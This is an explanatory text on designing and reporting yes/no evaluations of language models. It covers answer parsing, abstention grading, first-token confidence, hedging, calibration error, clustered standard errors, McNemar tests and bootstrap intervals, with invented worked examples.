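### Forcing a readable answer

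The invented case assumes that 7 of the unreadable answers were already right. A real evaluator would know only that the parser failed on the first reply and found a correct answer in the second. The model may have changed its answer between the two replies, or reached one only in the second. Without more evidence, the true content effect in that case could be anywhere from 0 to 7 points.

Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of the first and final replies, added a line such as "Final answer (a single letter):", and let the model produce only a valid option. For GSM8K, they allowed only numbers. Every answer was now readable, so if format explained the original gain, the change in accuracy should shrink to the content effect. They measured how much of the gap closed:

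$$1 - \frac{|\text{forced change} - \text{content effect}|}{|\text{original change} - \text{content effect}|}$$

The paper reports a median of 71% across eight combinations in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Its table contains only six such combinations, but their median is also 71%. The gap closed completely for Qwen 2B and 4B on ARC, which both fall below the 8% cut-off.

Format thus explains most of these gains, but perhaps not all. On MMLU, Qwen 4B and 9B still gained about 5 points each when every answer was readable. In a simpler test with the older prompts, the researchers continued each unreadable first reply with "Therefore, my final answer is". For Qwen 4B on GSM8K, this produced the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 19% for a full review. On MMLU, the full review did better, at 56% against 41%, so it must have done more than fix the format.

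The results of forcing an answer would be harder to interpret on yes/no questions. If 10 replies stopped before reaching any conclusion, forcing a "yes" or "no" would make about 5 of them correct by chance. Counting those 5 as answers the model had reached in the first pass would overstate the role of format.

The content effect covers only questions on which both answers are readable, and revision affects which questions those are. If hard questions lead to long reviews that get cut off, those questions drop out, and revision may look less harmful than it was. The finding that small models change more answers, usually for the worse, rests on only two smaller and two larger Qwen models. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so an exact test can't give a $p$-value below 1/3.

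The split also assumes that the parser has read every readable answer correctly. An early version of the parser accepted any standalone letter when it found no marked answer. In two ARC runs, the model confirmed that letter in only 28% to 43% of the replies checked. A yes/no parser that searches for the word "no" could similarly misread "There is no doubt that they reached the final" as a no.

Some grading errors cancel out. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the program that compared answers as text rejected 92 of Qwen 4B's 326 readable answers that an algebra program accepted. The content effect was the same under both programs because the text program treated first and final answers alike. But the accuracy it measured was far too low, and any calibration measure that used its verdicts would also be wrong.

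### When graders disagree about abstention

A reply such as "Probably not, but I can't confirm it" could count as "no" or as an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon compared three ways of classifying replies to short-answer questions. Two used language models as graders, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The third was a fixed rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, then checked the rest against a list of accepted answers. Moon also labelled 240 random replies without knowing which model wrote them, and resolved disagreements with a second rater, Anthropic's Claude.

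| Grader | Agrees with Qwen3-30B on abstention | Agrees with Qwen3-30B on correctness | Agrees with the checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | – | – | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.5% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Fixed rule | 93.8% | 92.9% | 83.8% |

Agreement on abstention was 94%, but the disagreements weren't spread evenly. On average, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and Qwen3-30B labelled another 7.7% as abstentions without such a declaration. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked this declaration, so the fixed rule found almost none.

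The verdicts on two of Moon's hypotheses changed under the fixed rule. The first hypothesis was that models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold. With Qwen3-30B as grader, they answered 6.2 percentage points more often, a small but detectable effect. Under the fixed rule, they answered 3.2 points less often.

The second hypothesis was that models withhold more correct answers than they would by abstaining on the questions they had rated themselves least likely to know. The excess was −0.059 when Qwen3-30B graded the replies and +0.172 when the fixed rule did, so only the fixed rule's result supports the hypothesis. But the fixed rule left only four of the 12 models with enough abstentions to analyse. For those four, the excess with Qwen3-30B was +0.002, so part of the reversal came from losing the other eight models. The fixed rule was also the least accurate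 grader, so its results should count for less. Moon didn't test whether the two language-model graders agreed on both hypotheses across all the replies.

The method used to identify abstentions can change a score substantially. For 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 7B at $t = 0.75$, the average score was −0.27 points per question with Qwen3-30B's abstention labels and −0.54 with the fixed rule's, using the same underlying answers. The rule counted 143 replies as answers that Qwen3-30B had counted as abstentions, and did the reverse for 64. When OLMo had to answer those 143 questions, it got only 18% right, so treating them as answers lowered the total score by about 2.3 points each. On yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time, the loss would be about 1 point each.

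Replies cut off by the length limit cause a similar problem. An early version of the small model SmolLM3 hit the limit on 99% of its replies, and Qwen3-30B labelled most of them as abstentions. That version scored +0.16, better than always abstaining, while a later version that usually finished its replies scored −1.08.

A strict reply format removes most of the ambiguity about whether a model abstained. When Moon told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the fixed rule and Qwen3-30B disagreed about abstention on 0.4% of replies, down from about 9%. But the instruction also made models abstain far more often.

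### Confidence in an answer the model didn't give

An evaluation that takes the answer from the text and the confidence from the first token can pair one answer with the confidence for the other. Suppose a model's reply to the Sharks question starts with "The" with probability 0.70, "No" with 0.20 and "Yes" with 0.10. Comparing only "No" and "Yes" gives a confidence of 0.67 in "no". The model then writes "The Sharks played in the 2016 final, so yes." The parser extracts "yes", and the evaluation records it with a confidence of 0.67, although the first-token estimate for "yes" was 0.33.

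*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first tokens were a poor match for the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and were more sensitive to prompt format. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were more robust than first tokens when the researchers varied the questions. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

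More recent results suggest the risk depends heavily on the prompt. In Moon's experiments, the option letters together held less than half of the first-token probability in 3% to 37% of multiple-choice trials, depending on the model. When Moon asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, this happened on at most 0.4% of questions. But when Moon asked "Do you know the answer to this question?", also with two options, it happened on 82% of questions for one version of Tulu 3, so having only two options doesn't guarantee that the first token carries the answer.

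Renormalising the probabilities of "yes" and "no" hides how much probability the model gave to other responses. Probabilities of 0.02 for "no" and 0.01 for "yes" give the same confidence as 0.60 and 0.30. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) acknowledges that adding up the probabilities of each option's spellings misses other ways of continuing the sentence. In its tests, instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on the listed options, so the omission mattered little. An evaluator can check whether this holds by looking at the total probability of the listed options before dividing by it.

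*The First Token Knows* (2026) reads confidence a little later, at the first token that carries part of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". This solves the problem for "Answer: no", but not for a reply that reasons before it reaches a verdict. The method also reports how concentrated the probability is, not the chance of being correct. If $H$ is the entropy of the $K$ most likely tokens, after renormalising, the score is

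$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

With $K = 2$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.53. A program that compared that score directly with a threshold of 0.75 would reject an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.9.

When a reply opens with reasoning, its first token may reflect little more than a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K. Forcing the model to start with its twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 0.0000003, barely changed its accuracy. The same change lowered the base model's accuracy from 70% to 55%. These results apply only to yes/no replies that don't open with the answer, because forcing "Yes" instead of "No" would change the answer.

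A model's answer can also change between the prompt that measures confidence and the one that produces the scored reply. Moon found that models declined more correct answers, by 0.068 on average, than they would have by abstaining on the answers with the lowest P(True). The difference fell to 0.013 when the comparison included only questions with the same answer under two of the prompts, so part of the apparent effect may have come from comparing decisions about one answer with confidence in another.

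### Adding and removing hedges

A pipeline can also reword an answer to show doubt. According to Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke and colleagues (2022) introduced linguistic calibration to reduce chatbots' overconfidence. In this approach, the wording of a reply reflects how likely it is to be correct. An uncertain model might say "Possibly Los Angeles" when asked for the largest city in the United States.

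Hedges such as "possibly" and "I guess" are hard to score because they have no agreed probability. Even "I think there's an 80% chance" is ambiguous, because it could describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are correct.

Jiang and colleagues make the claim vaguer instead of adding a hedge. They have Llama 3 8B answer a question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they add similar ones, then ask GPT-4o to write a claim that covers the whole set. For example, if most answers for the date of Brexit were 2020 and some were 2019 or 2016, they would add 2019 before 2016. They use questions with known answers to determine how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to meet a chosen accuracy target, with a statistical guarantee like the ones for abstention thresholds.

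In one example, "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "Miguel Díaz was born in the year 1994". At a stricter setting, it became "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost useless. The founding date of the United States stayed the same at every setting shown.

Vaguer claims were more often correct on two sets of short-answer questions, and on the harder set they did much better than abstention at a comparable setting. But the grader accepted any claim that was relevant and consistent with the correct answer. The small model beat GPT-4o on the harder set, but that comparison is therefore between vague answers and specific ones. The claims became less informative as they became more accurate, according to the researchers' own measure.

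The experiment excluded yes/no questions, and the method is of little use for them. Suppose 80 of the 100 samples are "no" and 20 are "yes". If a claim has to cover 80 samples or fewer, the answer is "no". If it has to cover more, the answer is "yes or no", which is always true and gives the user no information. Saying that the Sharks have reached a Stanley Cup final would answer a different question. The method therefore becomes an ordinary confidence threshold for choosing between an answer and "Unknown".

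The only answer between "no" and "Unknown" is a hedge such as "probably not", and its effect on the score depends on how the grader treats it. Suppose a rewriting step adds "probably" to the 30 answers at confidence 0.60 in the 100-question example. If the grader ignores the word, accuracy stays at 73%. If it counts the hedge as an abstention, coverage drops to 70% and selective accuracy rises to 81%, the same result as relabelling those answers "Unknown". If it converts "probably" to a number, calibration depends on the number chosen. Only 53% of these answers are correct, so even 0.60 would be too high.

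Removing hedges can do more damage. If a summary turns "probably not" into "no", and a program treats any unhedged answer as certain, the confidence recorded for those 30 answers rises from 0.60 to 1, and the Brier score worsens from 0.179 to 0.243.

In FOLIO, "Unknown" is a definite claim that the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement, so relabelling a hedged answer as "Unknown" doesn't weaken the claim. For example, the correct label for "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is "True". Relabelling a model's reply of "probably true" as "Unknown" replaces a cautious correct answer with a false claim about the premises.

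## How should a yes/no evaluation be designed and reported?

When a pipeline raises accuracy from 65% to 68.5%, the model may have answered more accurately, or the parser may just have extracted answers from more of its replies. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by running the same questions under several conditions and saving every answer from every step. Detecting a one-percentage-point change can also take thousands of questions.

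### Choosing and dividing the questions

The simplest way to balance the labels is to include each claim with its exact negation. Half of the correct answers are then "yes", and a bias towards either word appears as a gap in accuracy between the two labels. Evaluators can also use the pairs to check whether P(yes) for a claim and P(yes) for its negation sum to 1. However, calibration on a balanced test won't carry over to an application where only 10% of the claims are true, unless someone adjusts P(yes) for that share.

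The evaluator then needs three separate sets of questions: one for developing the prompts and the parser, one for fitting the recalibration and choosing the abstention threshold, and one for the final test. A threshold chosen on the test questions would look better than it is. A claim and its negation should stay in the same set, since the answer to one reveals the answer to the other.

Chen and colleagues enforced this separation by encrypting the labels of half their questions until they had chosen a threshold on the other half. If the payoffs already determine $t$ and the recalibrated confidence is accurate, the threshold is $t$.

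### Running the test and keeping records

Each test question should go to the model at least twice in separate conversations, once with only "yes" and "no" allowed and once with "Unknown" added. The forced answers show how many correct answers the model loses by abstaining. Every question should get a forced answer, because following up only on abstentions, as Ling and colleagues did, gives the model a second attempt at those questions alone. The instructions should otherwise be identical, and if "Unknown" means "the premises don't settle it" rather than "I'm not sure", both prompts should explain that.

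The pipeline then starts from one of these first answers. Some answers will change by chance, so a useful control is to repeat the first prompt without asking for a revision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If repeating the prompt changes as many answers as asking for a revision does, the request for a revision probably had little effect.

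After every step, the evaluator should save the full text, the extracted label and P(yes), and note whether the model chose any "Unknown" label or the evaluator assigned it. P(yes) is safer to store than answer confidence because its meaning stays the same when the answer switches. Chen and colleagues asked for stated confidence in a separate branch of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence the revision.

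Before seeing any test results, the evaluator should also finalize the parser, the rule for handling unparseable replies, the value of $t$, the bins and the main statistical test. This is hard to do perfectly. After seeing unparseable answers, Chen and colleagues added a rule that excluded model-and-task combinations with too many of them, and they later repaired one of their parsers. They disclosed both changes and didn't describe the study as preregistered, so readers can take the changes into account when judging the results.

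### The before-and-after table

The main result should be a table of first and final answers for each correct label. In this invented test of 100 claims and their negations, the model may answer "Unknown", and the pipeline includes a second pass and a confidence threshold.

| Correct label | First answer | Final "yes" | Final "no" | Final "Unknown" | Final unparseable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
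| Yes | "Yes" | 52 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| Yes | "No" | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Yes | "Unknown" | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Unparseable | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Yes | All | 66 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 100 |
| No | "Yes" | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| No | "No" | 4 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 70 |
| No | "Unknown" | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| No | Unparseable | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| No | All | 13 | 71 | 15 | 1 | 100 |

The totals give the usual summary figures:

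| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 200 questions | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy, unparseable replies dropped | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| Coverage | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Selective accuracy | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| False abstention | 10.0% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy when the label is "yes" | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy when the label is "no" | 70.0% | 71.0% |

The pipeline raises accuracy if unparseable replies count as wrong and lowers it if the evaluator drops them. It gained 11 correct answers on questions where the parser couldn't read the first reply. Among questions with a readable label both times, 14 became correct and 18 stopped being correct, so the whole gain came from replies becoming readable.

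Seven of those 18 switched to the wrong answer and 11 became "Unknown". Six wrong answers also became "Unknown". At $t = 0.75$, where an error loses 3 points, abstaining on the 11 correct answers loses 11 points and abstaining on the 6 wrong ones saves 18, so the 17 new abstentions add 7 points overall.

The table doesn't show whether an "Unknown" came from the model or the threshold, so a full report would split that column or give one table per step. It also contains no confidences, so calibration results need to be reported separately, before and after. If the test includes questions whose correct answer is "Unknown", the table needs a third block of rows for them.

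### How precise is a measured accuracy?

A standard error estimates how far a result would typically be from the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In the 100-question example, 30 answers had a confidence of 0.80, and 70% of them were correct. The standard error of that accuracy is 8.4 percentage points, so the 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 525 answers in that bin alone.

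The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. If all 30 answers were correct, for example, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, avoids this. It runs from 89% to 100% for 30 correct out of 30, and from 52% to 83% for 21 out of 30.

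Negated pairs break the assumption of independence, as do several questions about the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $s_{ic}$ is 1 or 0 for question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

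Suppose a model gets both questions right in 70 of 100 pairs and both wrong in the other 30. The clustered standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 3.2 if the 200 answers were independent. The clustered standard error is zero for a model that always says "yes", because exactly one answer in every pair is correct. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error.

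### Testing a change on the same questions

Comparing the accuracies before and after a revision as if they came from separate tests wastes information. Most questions have the same result both times, and these can't show whether the revision helped. McNemar's test uses only the $b$ recoveries and $c$ harms:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

In Zhang's BoolQ results for Llama 3.1 70B, there were 122 recoveries and 159 harms, so $z = -37/\sqrt{281} = -2.2$. If harm and recovery were equally likely, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give $z = -1.4$, which is not significant at the 5% level. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When LLMs get significantly worse* about models compressed to run more cheaply.

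When few answers change between correct and incorrect, an exact binomial test is better than $z$. Kübler and colleagues use one that tests only for a loss, but a revision can help or harm, so a two-sided test is more suitable. In the invented table, 25 answers became correct and 18 became incorrect, which gives $z = 1.1$. The 3.5-point gain could therefore be chance, even before accounting for the negated pairs, which McNemar's test treats as independent.

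The test also helps to plan the number of questions. If a share $f$ of them will change between correct and incorrect, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy of $\delta$ at the 5% level needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,f}{\delta^2}$$

This follows from Miller's sample-size formula, because $f$ is approximately the variance of the change on one question. For Llama, $f$ was 8.6%, so detecting a 1-point change would take about 6,700 questions, twice as many as BoolQ's validation set has, and detecting a 3-point change would take about 750. Many of the changes of less than a point in Zhang's study are therefore too small to interpret for a single model.

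Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. This preserves the test's ability to detect a change, but accuracy and calibration on the remaining questions no longer represent the original set.

### Bootstrap intervals for ECE and risk-coverage curves

ECE and the area under a risk-coverage curve have no simple formula for their standard error, so evaluators usually use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of questions from the test with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

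To compare two stages of a pipeline, the program must keep each question's first and final answers and their confidences together in every draw, and calculate the difference in ECE on each draw. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method for changes in ECE, AUROC and accuracy after fine-tuning. With negated pairs, the program should draw whole pairs, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) does with its pairs of test items.

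An ECE interval that excludes zero isn't evidence of miscalibration, because chance errors alone make ECE positive, and resampling adds more of them. In the 100-question example, the resampled ECEs would average about 0.08, although the original ECE is 0.07. Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling can estimate an ECE's variance but not its bias.

A better check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. Such a model would have an ECE of 0.07 or more in about 23% of tests this size. Subtracting one ECE from another cancels some of the bias, but less if one stage answers far fewer questions. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark, reports its calibration error without an interval, so readers can't tell which small differences matter.

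For a risk-coverage curve, the program should sort the answers again and recompute the whole curve on every draw. To compare models at 80% coverage, it should also find a new threshold each time. To predict how a deployed threshold will perform, it should keep that threshold fixed and let both coverage and risk vary. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives paired intervals for the area under a similar curve of accuracy against coverage.

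### Why one run isn't enough

Repeating a run reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true/false questions right. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the second isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could reverse the order.

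Let $V_q$ be the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right, and $V_a$ the average variance between repeated answers to one question. With $K$ runs of $n$ questions, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_a}{K}\right)$$

In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $V_q = 1/12$ and $V_a = 1/6$. On 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one run, 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four, and more runs can't bring it below 2.9. The analyst should average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error, because ten answers to each of 100 questions aren't 1,000 independent results.

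Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, doesn't solve the problem. In this example, it turns every chance of being right into 0 or 1, and the standard error is 5.0 points again. It can also change the accuracy. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions, its expected accuracy is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature zero. An evaluation should therefore use the same settings as users will. When the reply is a single "yes" or "no" token, the probability of the correct token gives the expected score for each question without repeated runs.

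Answers can also vary at temperature zero, since rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found persistent variation across ten identical runs on longer tasks and warns that a 3-point gain in a single run may be due to chance. The effect is probably smaller for one-word answers than for answers that follow long reasoning.

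### Which summary to report

A leaderboard should reward every model for the same behaviour. The average score at a published $t$ above 0.5 does this, as long as the prompt states the payoffs. The leaderboard should also report the Brier score from the forced answers, because a model can't improve that score by skipping hard questions.

ECE is a poor basis for ranking models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared pairs of models before and after using three methods to control for differences in accuracy. In 86 of 120 comparisons, at least one method changed which model had the lower ECE, although both intervals excluded zero for only 31 reversals.

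Error bars on a leaderboard can also mislead. Wang points out that one bar per model can't describe every pairwise comparison, since similar models tend to succeed on the same questions. Comparing six models also involves 15 pairs, some of which will differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

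When the penalty for an error in a deployment is known, the most useful result is the average payoff at the chosen threshold, measured on questions from that application. Coverage and selective accuracy show how many questions are left for people to answer and how far they can trust the model's answers to the others. If the threshold isn't settled, the risk at a few levels of coverage is a reasonable substitute. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports it at 80% and 90% coverage.

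One kind of error may also matter more than the other. In the invented table, the pipeline reduces wrong answers from 34 to 30, but wrong "yes" answers rise from 12 to 13. If a wrong "yes" has a weight of 10 and a wrong "no" a weight of 1, the weighted total rises from 142 to 147. Zhang's formula for the value of revision similarly gives a harm $\lambda$ times the weight of a recovery. Olmo 3.1 32B's 96 recoveries and 40 harms on BoolQ would justify revision only if $\lambda$ were below 2.4, before accounting for the extra computation.

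A study of what a model knows should rely on forced answers, because the prompt strongly affects how often the model answers "Unknown". But forced accuracy alone isn't enough. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75%, as would a model that is 75% sure of every answer. If both report their confidence accurately, the first has an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.125, and the second has an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.188.
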